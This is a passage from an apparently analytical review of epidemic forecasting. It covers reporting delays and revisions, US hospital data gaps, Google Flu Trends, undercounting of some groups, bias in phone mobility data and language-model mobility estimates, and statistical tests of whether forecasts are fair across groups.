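Other reporting problems produce different false patterns. A laboratory that clears a backlog of 150 old reports in one week turns weekly counts of 100, 100, 100 into 100, 100, 250, which looks like the start of an outbreak. If officials broaden the case definition and the count rises by 30 per cent, the series looks as if 30 per cent more people had fallen ill. Revisions can also lower the counts. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a real-time forecasting project in the winter of 2025 in which hospitals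 added some COVID-19 admissions late and reclassified others afterwards as unrelated to the virus.

Forecasting software usually keeps producing forecasts after a data stream stops, using whatever history it receives. If the last count is six weeks old, a forecast for next week is a seven-week-ahead forecast, and the user has to notice this.

### How large revisions are

*Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021) uses weekly snapshots of 21 COVID-19 signals for the 50 US states to compare the first published values with the final ones. For half of the signals, the average gap was at least 32 per cent of the final value. Deaths, which the US hub's teams were forecasting, had an average gap of only about 5 per cent, but still took around three weeks to settle. Signals settled in about a week and a half on average in Georgia and in nearly four weeks in Texas, so a simple rule such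 as dropping the last two weeks of data would discard reliable values in Georgia and keep unreliable ones in Texas.

A count that has stopped changing may not be final. In one example from the paper, the published value rises from 223 to 236, stays there for a week and then jumps to 404.

Fast digital signals, such as phone-based measures of movement, were not a safe alternative, as they had an average gap of 108 per cent. This matters for general models that accept additional series, since a user may add such a signal because it arrives early.

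### US hospital data since 2024

FluSight depends on the weekly counts of influenza admissions that hospitals report to the National Healthcare Safety Network. The federal government paused mandatory reporting in 2024, and CDC omits the figures from 27 April to 31 October of that year. Reporting is mandatory again but far from complete. In mid-November 2026, CDC reported that fewer than 80 per cent of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week, both nationally and in each of 30 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It warned that low reporting could affect the forecasts' validity.

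The list grew from 17 states in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) to 31 states and the national total in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026). It does not give the share of admissions that is missing. If 75 per cent of hospitals report and the rest are small ones with 5 per cent of the patients, dividing the count by 0.75 to correct for them would overstate admissions by 27 per cent. Late reports may also raise the figures later.

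FluSight's forecasts predict how many admissions hospitals will report. Where many hospitals never report, a forecast can score well and still understate the number of patients who need a bed.

The federal shutdown in autumn 2025 interrupted updates to several CDC data sources. IZ Summit Partners (2025), an immunisation network, wrote in mid-November that CDC was not updating FluView (its weekly flu report), hospital data or forecasting data on its website. Georgia paused its own flu report because it lacked CDC's data, and News From The States explains that some of the state's hospitals report only to CDC. FluView was back by 18 November, but CDC had not updated its wastewater data since before the shutdown, according to Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025).

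Some interruptions began before the shutdown and were not caused by it. HealthDay's *Long Pauses in CDC Surveillance Databases May Compromise Public Health Decision Making* (2026) reports that researchers audited CDC's data catalogue on 28 October 2025, during the shutdown, and found that 38 of the 82 databases with a history of at least monthly updates had stopped. Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* dates the pauses to the spring of 2025 or before. It also reports that most of the databases concerned vaccines, so the effect on flu admissions forecasts was probably small. The American College of Physicians' *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have halted updates* calls for every federal database to display whether it is current, why any pause occurred and when updates should resume. Forecasters could then mark the affected weeks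 as missing.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the shutdown worsened forecasts. CDC has since filled in at least part of the gap in the data. Its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) covers the week ending 25 October, in the middle of the shutdown. A test that uses today's record would therefore give a model data that no forecaster had at the time, and could easily underestimate the shutdown's effect.

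### Filling gaps with the last value

Many programs need a number for every week, and the easiest way to fill a missing week is to repeat the last reported value. FluSight's baseline also repeats the last value, which is reasonable because the result is labeled as a forecast and has an interval around it. But when someone fills a gap in the input data this way, the model receives guesses as if they were observations.

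Suppose weekly admissions are 100, 120, 144, 173, 207 and 249, but the fourth and fifth values are missing. Filling the gap by repeating the last reported value gives 100, 120, 144, 144, 144 and 249. Admissions then seem to stop growing for two weeks and jump by 73 per cent in the next, so a forecast made during the gap may be too low and one made just after it may be much too high.

Repeating the last reported value is worse when the gap is long. If a state had 1,000 influenza admissions a week when reporting stopped in spring, repeating that value would create six months of heavy influenza that never happened. When reporting resumed at 200 and rising, the series would show a drop from 1,000 to 200 just as the new season began. The invented weeks would also distort the mean and standard deviation that a model such as Chronos-2 uses for scaling.

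Filling gaps with repeated values can also make forecast intervals too narrow. The baseline that Dudley and colleagues used calculates its intervals from past week-to-week changes, counting each one as both a rise and a fall. Every repeated value adds a change of zero. In a one-year record with a 27-week gap, about as long as the one in 2024, more than half of the changes would be zero, and the 50 per cent interval for the following week would shrink almost to a single number.

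Deleting the missing weeks is no better, because it puts November straight after April and shifts the yearly cycle by half a year. Marking them as missing is usually best, and Chronos-2 allows this. A second source can also fill the gap. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) extends its RSV record with a separate hospitalisation series for the period when CDC's data were missing or not consistently usable. This works only if the two sources overlap long enough to compare their levels. If one includes twice as many patients as the other, the join will look like a sudden doubling or halving of the disease.

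### Google Flu Trends

Google tried to avoid reporting delays with Google Flu Trends, a statistical model that estimated current flu-like illness from web searches. Unlike a general forecasting model, it was built only for influenza and produced nowcasts rather than forecasts.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tested how closely each of 50 million common queries followed the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in nine US regions. They kept the best 45 and fitted

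$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

where P is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(P) is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). On 42 later weeks of data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures and were available one to two weeks sooner.

Google Flu Trends clearly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. Flu-like illness peaked at 2.7 per cent of visits nationally that spring, while the model's highest estimate was 1.5 per cent (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). In September 2009 Google released a new version that used data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).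 In the winter of 2012–13 the new version overestimated the national peak at 10.6 per cent of visits, when the observed peak was 6.1 per cent, and placed it three weeks late.

Even for that winter, Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 between the estimates and CDC's figures. R² and correlation measure whether two curves rise and fall together, so estimates can be far too high and still score well. The original correlation of 0.97 was therefore weak evidence that the estimates were at the right level.

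The 2009 failure is easier to explain. Ginsberg and colleagues had fitted the model only to weeks in ordinary flu seasons, because CDC provided no data for the rest of the year, and the pandemic began in spring. Their method also ranked searches about high-school basketball among the 100 best predictors, since the basketball and flu seasons coincide. Those searches did not make the final 45, but they show how easily a query can track winter instead of influenza.

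The popular explanation for Google Flu Trends' overestimates in 2012–13 is that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic could inflate the estimates. Another explanation is that Google's changes to its search engine altered what people typed. Both are plausible, but outsiders could not test either directly because Google never published the model's 45 queries. Olson and colleagues also describe changes in search behaviour, and differences in who fell ill and where, only as possible causes.

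There is better evidence that Google updated the model too rarely. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected each estimate with a regression on the previous three weeks of Google's and CDC's figures. This cut the mean squared error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also found that search data improved estimates of current flu when researchers continually re-estimated the relationship between searches and illness. The correction used only data available at the time, so Google could have avoided the worst errors, although neither study identifies what caused them.

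Kandula and Shaman's comparison was also fairer than most earlier ones. Critics had measured Google's errors against CDC's final figures without checking how far CDC's first figures were from those final figures. When 2012–13 is excluded, Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of CDC's first figures, and the two errors were almost equal in the region that includes California.

Like Google Flu Trends, a zero-shot general model has fixed parameters, but it receives recent official counts each time it makes a forecast, which Google Flu Trends did not. The risk is more similar when a user adds search data as a second input or uses them to replace late counts. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Google's estimates in place of counts for recent weeks that CDC had not released or might revise heavily. A large error in those estimates would enter the forecast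 as if it were a change in the disease.

### Estimating the final counts

The most direct remedy is to nowcast the recent weeks before forecasting. If hospitals have usually reported 60 per cent of admissions by this stage, the 104 in the worked example becomes 104 / 0.6, or 173, the correct figure.

The share varies. If it could be anything from 50 to 70 per cent, the estimate ranges from 149 to 208. With 144 admissions the week before, that means growth of between 3 and 44 per cent. A forecaster who enters 173 as though it were certain will get an interval that is too narrow. It would be better to run the general model on many plausible versions of the recent weeks and combine the forecasts.

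A correction based on past delays also fails when the delays change, as they may over a holiday or during a shutdown. Dividing the number of patients reported so far by the share usually reported by that point assumes that revisions only add patients, which was not true in New Zealand.

More elaborate methods learn revision patterns from many signals at once. Kamarthi and colleagues' neural network, Back2Future, improved the forecasts of leading COVID-19 models, including the hub's ensemble, by 6.65 to 11.24 per cent. None of those models was a general model, but it should be possible to use Back2Future with one, since it needs only a model's past forecasts and an archive of past revisions. However, no such archive exists for a new disease or reporting system, for which a zero-shot forecast is most attractive.

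### Testing on data vintages

*Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) recommends a fair test in which the model receives only the data available on each forecast date. Data vintages, saved copies of the data as they stood on past dates, make this test possible, but they do not improve a forecast.

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) shows how much data revisions can affect comparisons between forecasts. It re-examines a *Nature* study by Aygün and colleagues of an AI system that writes forecasting software but is not itself a general forecasting model. The study reported that the system's weighted interval score for COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25 was 11 per cent lower than that of CDC's ensemble. But the system had used final data, while the hub's teams had used what was available each week.

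In 18 per cent of the state-weeks, the last available count was later revised by more than 25 per cent. In those state-weeks, the new system's weighted interval score (lower is better) was 31 per cent lower than the ensemble's. The two systems had equal scores where the count was revised by 1 per cent or less. Nine of the 1,430 state-weeks accounted for a fifth of the new system's total advantage.

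Bracher and Funk conclude that the revised data explain virtually all of the gain. That may be slightly too strong, because the system was still 8 per cent better where revisions were between 1 and 5 per cent. But across state-weeks with revisions of no more than 10 admissions, its advantage was only 2 per cent. The flawed test doesn't prove that the method is bad, since a modified version of the system later topped the leader boards for all three hub diseases in live forecasting in 2025–26.

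Good records of the data as they stood on past dates are not always available. When Kandula and Shaman wrote, the initial figures for flu-like illness were public for the nation and its regions but not for states. Even an archived version can contain information from after its date. Delphi notes that processing a wastewater dataset involves "some amount of time travel", so it is unclear how much of the original revision remains visible.

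### Training on imperfect data

Developers can also expose a model to reporting errors during training, as Dudley and colleagues did for Mantis. In most of its simulated epidemics, the share of cases reported starts between 5 and 40 per cent and moves towards between 25 and 85 per cent over one to twelve months. In the simulations, reports also drop at weekends, about one laboratory batch in 200 is unreliable, and cases appear up to three weeks late.

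These delays differ from backfill. In the simulator, a case from Monday may appear in Thursday's count and stay there. In hospital data organised by admission date, the hospital later adds the case to Monday's count, so the most recent values are too low at first. The simulator's description includes no such revisions and no reporting pauses. Mantis may therefore have learned to handle delayed curves without learning that a drop at the end may reflect incomplete reporting.

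Developers could add incomplete final weeks to the training data of either Mantis or a general model. The model would then need a way to distinguish prompt reporting systems from slow ones, or it would correct both by the same amount. Developers could supply the percentage of hospitals reporting as a second series, which Chronos-2 can accept, but it is unclear whether a zero-shot model would use it properly.

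### Widening or withholding the forecast

A wider interval better reflects the uncertainty when data are poor, but it does not correct a forecast that gets the direction of the trend wrong. If the model in the worked example continued the apparent decline and forecast 83 admissions, an interval centred on 83 would have to extend 124 in each direction to reach the true 207, and its lower end would fall below zero. It would be more useful to correct the recent counts first and then widen the interval for the remaining uncertainty.

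Withholding forecasts also has a drawback. If CDC had withheld them wherever fewer than 80 per cent of hospitals reported, it would have published none for 30 states or for the nation as a whole in mid-November 2026. Some planners would presumably have extended the latest counts by eye, and those counts were missing the same reports. CDC instead publishes the forecasts with a warning, which is defensible if users read the warning.

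In its review of the 2023–24 season, CDC left out forecasts for Massachusetts from 9 December 2023 because of concerns about data quality. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the published scores therefore exclude a case in which the data failed.

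## What does a model learn when some groups are undercounted?

An infection that nobody tests for never enters the record, unlike a late report, which usually arrives eventually. The ascertainment rate is the share of true infections that appear in the reported counts, and it can differ between groups and between places. Both general models and models built for epidemics usually forecast the reported counts, so their forecasts understate illness most where the ascertainment rate is lowest.

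### Two districts with equal need

Suppose two districts will each have 1,000 infections next week, but the first detects 50 per cent of its infections and the second 25 per cent. A perfect forecast of reported cases would be 500 for the first and 250 for the second. If an official divides 90 courses of treatment in proportion to the forecasts, the first district gets 60 and the second gets 30, even though both have the same number of infections. Because the forecasts match the reports exactly, no accuracy score based on those reports would reveal the problem.

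Forecast errors can make the undercounting even harder to notice. If both forecasts are 10 per cent too low, they miss by 50 reports in the first district and by 25 in the second. The undercounted district then seems to have the better forecast when error is measured in cases per resident.

Dividing each forecast by its district's ascertainment rate gives 1,000 infections in each district, so each would get 45 courses. The official would have to estimate the rates, but even a rough estimate helps. If the official thinks the second district detects a third of its infections when it actually detects a quarter, the split is 51 to 39.

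A reasonable objection to the equal split is that doctors may be able to treat only people who have tested positive. In that case, giving the districts 60 and 30 courses would cover 12 per cent of diagnosed patients in each, while giving each district 45 would cover 9 per cent in the first and 18 per cent in the second. The equal split would then help undiagnosed people in the second district only if more testing came with the treatment.

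Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting*, warn that undercounting can reinforce itself. A community with few tests records few cases, so models forecast few cases and officials send resources, possibly including tests, elsewhere. The researchers draw on their work on the Google-Harvard model, which was built for COVID-19. They describe the loop as a risk but do not measure it.

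### Missing infections

According to Tsai and colleagues, Black and Hispanic communities in the United States had substantially less access to COVID-19 tests than White communities. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* notes that less testing in rural areas also led to fewer detected cases. Neither source gives the number of infections missed in each group's counts, so the rates of 50 and 25 per cent above are only illustrative. Antibody surveys could supply real figures because they can detect past infections in people who never took a test.

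People without insurance may avoid hospital, so admissions can understate severe illness among them. Small, poorly funded hospitals also find it harder to compile data, so Tsai and colleagues expect forecasts to be least accurate for the hospitals that serve the most vulnerable patients. They recommend giving deaths extra weight when training a model, because a death is harder to miss than a case. Someone using a general model zero-shot cannot change its training, but can forecast both deaths and cases and check whether districts rank in the same order on both.

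Undercounting also distorts a forecast for a whole state when an outbreak is concentrated in one group. Suppose half of infections are reported in one group and a quarter in another. If weekly infections stay at 100 in the first group and double from 400 to 800 in the second, total infections rise by 80 per cent, from 500 to 900, but reports rise by only 67 per cent, from 150 to 250.

### Missing and wrong race records

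A case reported without the patient's race still counts in the county total, and so does a death recorded under the wrong race. These errors don't change a forecast of the total unless someone discards the incomplete records. They do distort rates by race, which makes it harder to find out which groups the forecasts serve badly. The Forecast Hub audit lists misclassified deaths among the possible reasons for unequal accuracy, but this is a weak explanation for the forecasts it examined, which predicted total cases by county.

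*Health Disparities* (2021), from the CDC's National Center for Health Statistics, reports that death certificates underreport deaths by 33 per cent for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native people, and by 3 per cent for both Hispanic people and non-Hispanic Asian or Pacific Islander people. The audit gives the Native and Hispanic figures as rates for COVID-19 death certificates, but *Health Disparities* attributes them to research on death certificates in general. Race or Hispanic origin was missing from only 0.7 per cent of COVID-19 death records, so for Native people a wrong entry is probably a much bigger problem than a blank one.

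More recent research suggests that the effect on mortality statistics is large. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) linked 4.1 million people's answers to a 2008 census survey with death records up to 2019. Among people who had identified as American Indian or Alaska Native alone and later died, only 59 per cent had that race on their death certificates. Some people who had identified differently were recorded as Native, which partly offset the undercount, but there were still 1.26 deaths by self-identified race for every one recorded on death certificates. Native mortality was 5 per cent above the national average in official data, but 42 per cent above it when calculated using self-identified race.

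The misclassification was most common for deaths from heart disease and cancer and less common for deaths from violence, drugs and alcohol, so the general figure may be wrong for COVID-19. *Improving quality of mortality estimates* (2026) corrects the records for 2020 by linking them to the Indian Health Service's patient registry, but this method can only find people who had registered.

Small numbers can also remove a group from the analysis. The National Center for Health Statistics published county data on race only for counties with more than 100 COVID-19 deaths, which presumably excluded many rural counties. The Forecast Hub audit left American Indian and Alaska Native people out of its main analysis because they make up less than 1 per cent of the population in 79 per cent of counties. The audit's main results therefore omit the group for which CDC reports by far the largest misclassification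 figure.

### Who is missing from phone data

Phone mobility data, which show where people go and how much they travel, are a second source of bias. About half of the models in the Forecast Hub audit used them. Phones are less common in poor countries. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024) gives 122 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in high-income countries and 59 in low-income ones.

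*Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful early test. It examined a SafeGraph dataset based on about 47 million American devices whose users had agreed to location tracking. The CDC, California's government and several cities used the dataset during the pandemic. SafeGraph had concluded that its data were representative by assigning each phone the average demographics of its home neighbourhood, but that method cannot show whether the phones in a mixed neighbourhood belong mostly to its younger residents.

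Coston and colleagues chose polling places in North Carolina's 2018 general election because they needed places with an independent count of visitors and a record of their age and race. They matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places. For each place, they subtracted the average number of phones on the days before and after the election from the number on election day, to remove visitors who were not there to vote. They divided the result by the number of voters to get coverage. They excluded schools because the subtraction gave negative numbers there.

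Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). To check whether the type of building explained this, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. Election day had the most negative correlation of all 41 days for both age and race, which gives a p-value of 1 in 41, or about 0.024.

These correlations are weak, but the effect on an allocation can be large. Coston and colleagues divided the polling places at the median age share and the median race share, and calculated how much of a supply such as masks each group would get:

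| Voters at the polling places | Share using phone counts | Share using voter counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The phone data were also very noisy. Polling places with 20 extra phones on election day had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters, so SafeGraph alone is not reliable enough to rank individual sites, even if age and race are not a concern.

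The audit's results describe places rather than individuals, so low coverage in places with many older voters does not prove that the older voters were the ones without tracked phones. The evidence also comes from one state on one day, and a commercial vendor estimated the race of voters who had not stated it.

### Later studies of phone data

The bias that Coston and colleagues found in SafeGraph data in 2018 may have shrunk since then. *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* covers SafeGraph data from 2018 to 2022 and finds that the median bias for most population groups was within about 5 percentage points either way. People over 65 were not generally under-represented from 2020 to 2022. Hispanic people and people with low incomes were slightly under-represented over the five years, although the 2022 data over-represented low-income groups at state level.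 However, state averages could hide differences between places.

Some phones produce much more data than others, so people can be included in a dataset and still be undercounted. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) covers ten large US cities. In New York, a fifth of users produced about 60 per cent of the data. Neighbourhoods with many poor or Black residents generally produced less data. A high Black population share was associated with a reduction of up to 16.4 per cent in Los Angeles, but only up to 1.4 per cent in San Jose. A high share of graduates was associated with less data in New York and more in the other nine cities. When the researchers predicted each city's bias from the other nine, the predictions were considerably worse for half of the cities, so a single national correction is unlikely to work well.

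Coverage bias also depends on the data provider. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources with the census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Data combined from many apps had higher coverage in larger, wealthier and better-connected places, while Facebook's coverage was more even. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when coverage is perfectly equal, was 0.28 for the multi-app data and 0.12 for Facebook. Neighbouring municipalities tended to have similar bias, which could help correct the data in places without a recent census.

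A simple correction for undercounting is to use the same fraction of people from each income group. *The unequal effects of the health-economy tradeoff during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) uses phone data that covered 4.13 per cent of people in high-income areas and 2.3 per cent in low-income areas, so it randomly reduces every income group to 2.3 per cent. This makes the sample proportional across income groups, but it doesn't help if the poorer people in the sample travel differently from those outside it.

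In *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling*, Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues (2021) found that wealthy users' travel networks were denser and had more long-distance links. Simulations based on the biased data gave wrong estimates of how severe an epidemic would be and how fast it would spread. This is good evidence that biased mobility data can make a mechanistic model less accurate, but it doesn't show that adding mobility data makes forecasts less fair overall. In the Forecast Hub audit, error gaps between groups were mostly smaller among models that used mobility data, though those models may also have differed in other ways.

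The risk for general models depends on their inputs. Chronos-2 can accept a mobility series, but the version that forecasts for RespiCast uses only surveillance data, so this bias does not enter its forecasts directly.

### Language models as a substitute for phone data

Where phone data are unavailable, some researchers have tried using language models to estimate how people move. These models, which underlie chatbots, are trained on text and are not general forecasting models.

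In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) gave language models from eight families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, a description of a neighbourhood's population and buildings. The models had to classify residents' mobility as low, neutral or high on measures such as the area they covered and the distance they travelled. Across four US metropolitan areas, the best language model for each task averaged 43.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and 58.0 per cent for conventional models trained on local data.

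The mistakes were systematic, and Google's Gemma-3-27B, the best language model overall, made much the same associations in every city. It associated a larger Black population with lower mobility in all 25 cases where its answers showed a clear trend. It associated a larger Asian population with higher mobility in all 25 clear cases, although the phone data showed the opposite in 27 of 28. *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility* (2024) reports a related problem when language models use names that suggest race and gender to predict where individuals will go.

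Newer language models may do better than those tested, but the test was easier than the intended use because American cities are among the best-described places in the world. Abrar and colleagues also used phone data as the correct answer. They dropped users seen on 60 days or fewer and neighbourhoods with fewer than 20 devices, so the test left out the people whom phone data represent worst. A language model could score perfectly on this test and still reproduce the bias in phone data.

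### What pretraining can and cannot change

Pretraining on more diseases and countries cannot reveal a steady ascertainment rate. Scaling removes the level of a series, so if the two districts in the example have had the same epidemic, Chronos-2 receives identical inputs for both. The software then converts the forecasts back to 500 and 250. In practice, the lower counts would be noisier. If chance decides which infections each district detects, the typical variation is about 3 per cent of the 500 reports and 5 per cent of the 250. The model might therefore give the undercounted district a wider interval relative to its counts, but this would not account for the missing infections.

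A mechanistic model can represent ascertainment explicitly, which helps if the assumed rate is right. Suppose an epidemic in a district of 10,000 people stops growing once half of them have had the disease. A modeller who assumes 50 per cent ascertainment will expect the peak after 2,500 reported cases. If the true rate is 25 per cent, the peak will come after 1,250. A general model does not need this assumption, but the user also cannot enter a good local estimate.

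Pretraining could still affect which epidemic patterns a model forecasts well. Among general models, LPTM has clearly documented disease data, but all of its disease data and much of its other data are American. The real series used to train Chronos-2 and TimesFM are described too broadly to show which diseases or countries they cover. Chronos-2's linked training series were all artificial, so it did not learn from real data how an epidemic in one country relates to one in another. Mantis was trained only on simulations, not on data from any real country.

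Freely available health data probably covers the world unevenly. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, counted publications about electronic health records in 2024. Africa has 18.6 per cent of the world's population but accounted for 2.5 per cent of the studies, and South Asia has 24.2 per cent but accounted for 1.8 per cent. This is only an analogy, because research papers are not pretraining data.

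General models may work worse in countries missing from their pretraining data, but the accuracy studies discussed earlier did not test whether representation in that data explains the models' errors. A model trained mostly on data with one flu peak each winter might forecast poorly for a tropical country with two. *Global approaches to infectious disease surveillance and modeling* (2026), a review in *Nature Medicine*, warns that models trained on data from one region may perform poorly on data with different characteristics, but this warning is about machine learning in general. Simply comparing accuracy in rich and poor countries would not show whether pretraining data is the cause, because poor countries often have worse surveillance data, which would make any model less accurate.

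A better test would compare the standard version of Chronos-2 with the version trained only on artificial series, across many countries. The artificial series contain no country's data, so if the standard version's advantage were large in well-represented countries and small elsewhere, uneven pretraining data would be a likely cause.

### Places with too little data to train a model

Supporters of general models can reply that these models should help poorly served places most. A country with two years of records and no modelling team cannot train a good neural network, but it can run a general model at little or no cost.

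The accuracy studies give this reply some support. TimesFM forecast hand, foot and mouth disease well from only 100 weeks of history, and the tests of Mantis suggest that some form of pretraining helps when a disease's record is short. In *EpiCastBench*, general models also beat untuned networks on several datasets from Latin America.

However, none of the hand, foot and mouth data came from a low-income country. *EpiCastBench* also found general models less reliable on small datasets with many zeros, which are common where few people get tested. A zero may mean that nobody fell ill or that the clinic had no tests. The evidence therefore favours general models for places with short but reasonably complete records, though there is much less evidence about places with sparse surveillance.

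A general model can make up for a short record, but not for infections missing from it. If a country detects 5 per cent of its infections, even a perfect forecast of its reports will leave out the other 95 per cent. An antibody survey might be more useful than a better forecasting model, because it would help officials estimate the share of infections that are detected, which they need to compare districts fairly.

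## How can the fairness of an epidemic forecast be tested?

A fairness test compares forecast errors or intervals between groups of people or places. It needs only saved forecasts and the counts reported later, so an outsider can test a general model without seeing its training data. The methods below come from studies of purpose-built COVID-19 models and from other fields, and none of those studies tested a general forecasting model on an epidemic. All the tests treat reported counts as accurate, so they cannot detect whether some groups or places are undercounted more than others.

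### Five definitions of a fair forecast

Error parity requires forecast errors to have the same distribution in every group. *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) presents a statistical test of this for models that predict numbers. The evaluator chooses an error measure, such as f − y, its absolute value, its square, or (f − y)/y, where f is the forecast and y is the outcome. The Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values, then checks whether the groups' errors could plausibly come from one distribution. If not, the evaluator shuffles the group labels thousands of times to see whether chance could explain the differences in average error, spread, lopsidedness and frequency of extreme errors.

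Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested error parity on county forecasts of COVID-19 cases in 2021. The hub ensemble's forecasts were on average 10 per cent too low in counties with a high share of White residents and 6 per cent too low in other counties, where the errors varied slightly more (a standard deviation of 36 per cent, compared with 33 per cent). The forecasts fail error parity, but the test does not show which group had the worse forecasts.

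The study also dropped every county-week with fewer than 100 new cases, which can itself make forecasts look too low. Suppose a county has 90 cases in half its weeks and 110 in the other half, and the forecast is always 100. Only the weeks with 110 cases stay in the test, so the forecast appears 9 per cent too low. Gursoy and Kakadiaris present the case study as motivation for further work, not as conclusive evidence.

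A significance test also depends heavily on the amount of data. With tens of thousands of county-weeks, even a trivial difference can be significant, while with six counties a large one may not be. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2024), in *DemOpts*, therefore distinguish "hard" error parity, which means no statistically significant difference in average error, from "soft" error parity, which means that the ratio of average errors is close to 1:

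$$R = \frac{\text{mean error in the protected group's counties}}{\text{mean error in the reference group's counties}}$$

*Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods* (Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio, with White counties as the reference group. A ratio of 1.5 means that the protected group's errors are 50 per cent higher than those for White counties. The ratio measures the gap between the groups but not how large the errors are. If the error rises from 2 to 5 for White counties and from 4 to 5 for the protected group, the ratio improves from 2 to a perfect 1 even though both forecasts are worse, an effect known as levelling down.

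Awasthi and colleagues measure unfairness as the distance between R and 1, so the result depends on which group has the larger errors. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 both mean that one group's errors are twice the other's, but their distances from 1 are 0.5 and 1. Using the distance between the logarithm of R and 0 would remove this asymmetry.

Equal coverage requires that, in every group, intervals contain the outcome as often as stated. Testing for it detects overconfidence, which matters to a hospital that plans for the top of the interval. Evaluators should also check the width of the intervals, as with overall coverage.

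Forecasts for two groups can also have equally large errors in opposite directions. If forecasts are 50 admissions too high in one district and 50 too low in another, the first may waste staff time and the second may run out of beds. An evaluator can test whether forecasts are equally prone to over- or under-predict for each group by comparing the average of f − y between groups. Large errors can cancel out in this average, so the test cannot replace a comparison of absolute errors.

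*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes how to split the weighted interval score (WIS) of a quantile forecast into penalties for width, over-prediction and under-prediction. In the earlier example with quantiles of 60, 100 and 150 and an outcome of 170, the score of 42.7 consists of 6.0 for width and 36.7 for under-prediction.

The last test divides a model's average error by that of a simple baseline, separately for each group. A result above 1 means the baseline was more accurate for that group. This is a realistic danger, since *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that around two-thirds of the case models did no better than assuming case counts would stay the same. However, if the baseline is very inaccurate for one group, a model can improve on it greatly and still give that group poor forecasts.

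### The choice of scale can decide the result

County A has 100,000 people and 400 cases in a week. The forecast was 300, and the baseline missed by 200. County B has 10,000 people and 20 cases. The forecast was 10, and the baseline missed by 8.

| Measure of error | County A | County B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Cases per 100,000 people | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Percentage of actual cases | 25% | 50% | 2 |
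| Relative to the baseline's error | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

If county B represents the protected group, its error is a tenth of A's, equal to it, twice as large or 2.5 times as large, depending on how error is measured. Awasthi and colleagues divide errors by population, so their ratio would be 1, the ideal value. But county B had half as many cases per person as A, so the same error per person is twice as large per case.

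The right scale depends on what officials do with the forecast. If each county staffs its own hospital, A's shortfall of 100 is the bigger problem. But if a state divides 210 courses of treatment in proportion to the forecasts, A gets 203 and B gets 7, whereas a division by actual cases would have given them 200 and 10. B loses 3 of its 10 courses because its forecast was too low by a larger percentage. If both forecasts had been 25 per cent too low, the division would have been correct.

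With the counties combined, the model's total error is 110 cases and the baseline's is 208, so the model appears to cut the error almost in half. These totals hide the baseline's smaller error in B. An agency considering a general model should therefore compare it with the baseline in each group as well as overall.

Percentage errors tend to make groups with over-predictions look worse, because a forecast of double the actual number is wrong by 100 per cent, while a forecast of half is wrong by 50 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, both have an error of 0.69. County A's error on that scale is 0.29 and County B's is 0.69.

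*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* compared scores in raw counts with scores on the logarithmic scale, using forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub. The logarithmic scores were more equal across countries, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably. The scale can therefore affect which model an agency chooses and whether it considers that model fair. Neither percentages nor logarithms work when there are no cases, and an evaluator who drops those weeks will lose data mostly from small places.

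General models can have the same problem. Chronos-2 is trained using errors on scaled values, so large counties do not automatically get more weight. Its percentage errors could still be higher in small counties, because small counts vary proportionally more by chance.

### How overall coverage can hide a badly covered group

Suppose an evaluator checks 90 per cent intervals in 1,000 county-weeks, of which 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority group. The intervals contain the outcome in 837 of the majority group's county-weeks (93 per cent) and 63 of the minority group's (63 per cent). Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, or exactly 90 per cent.

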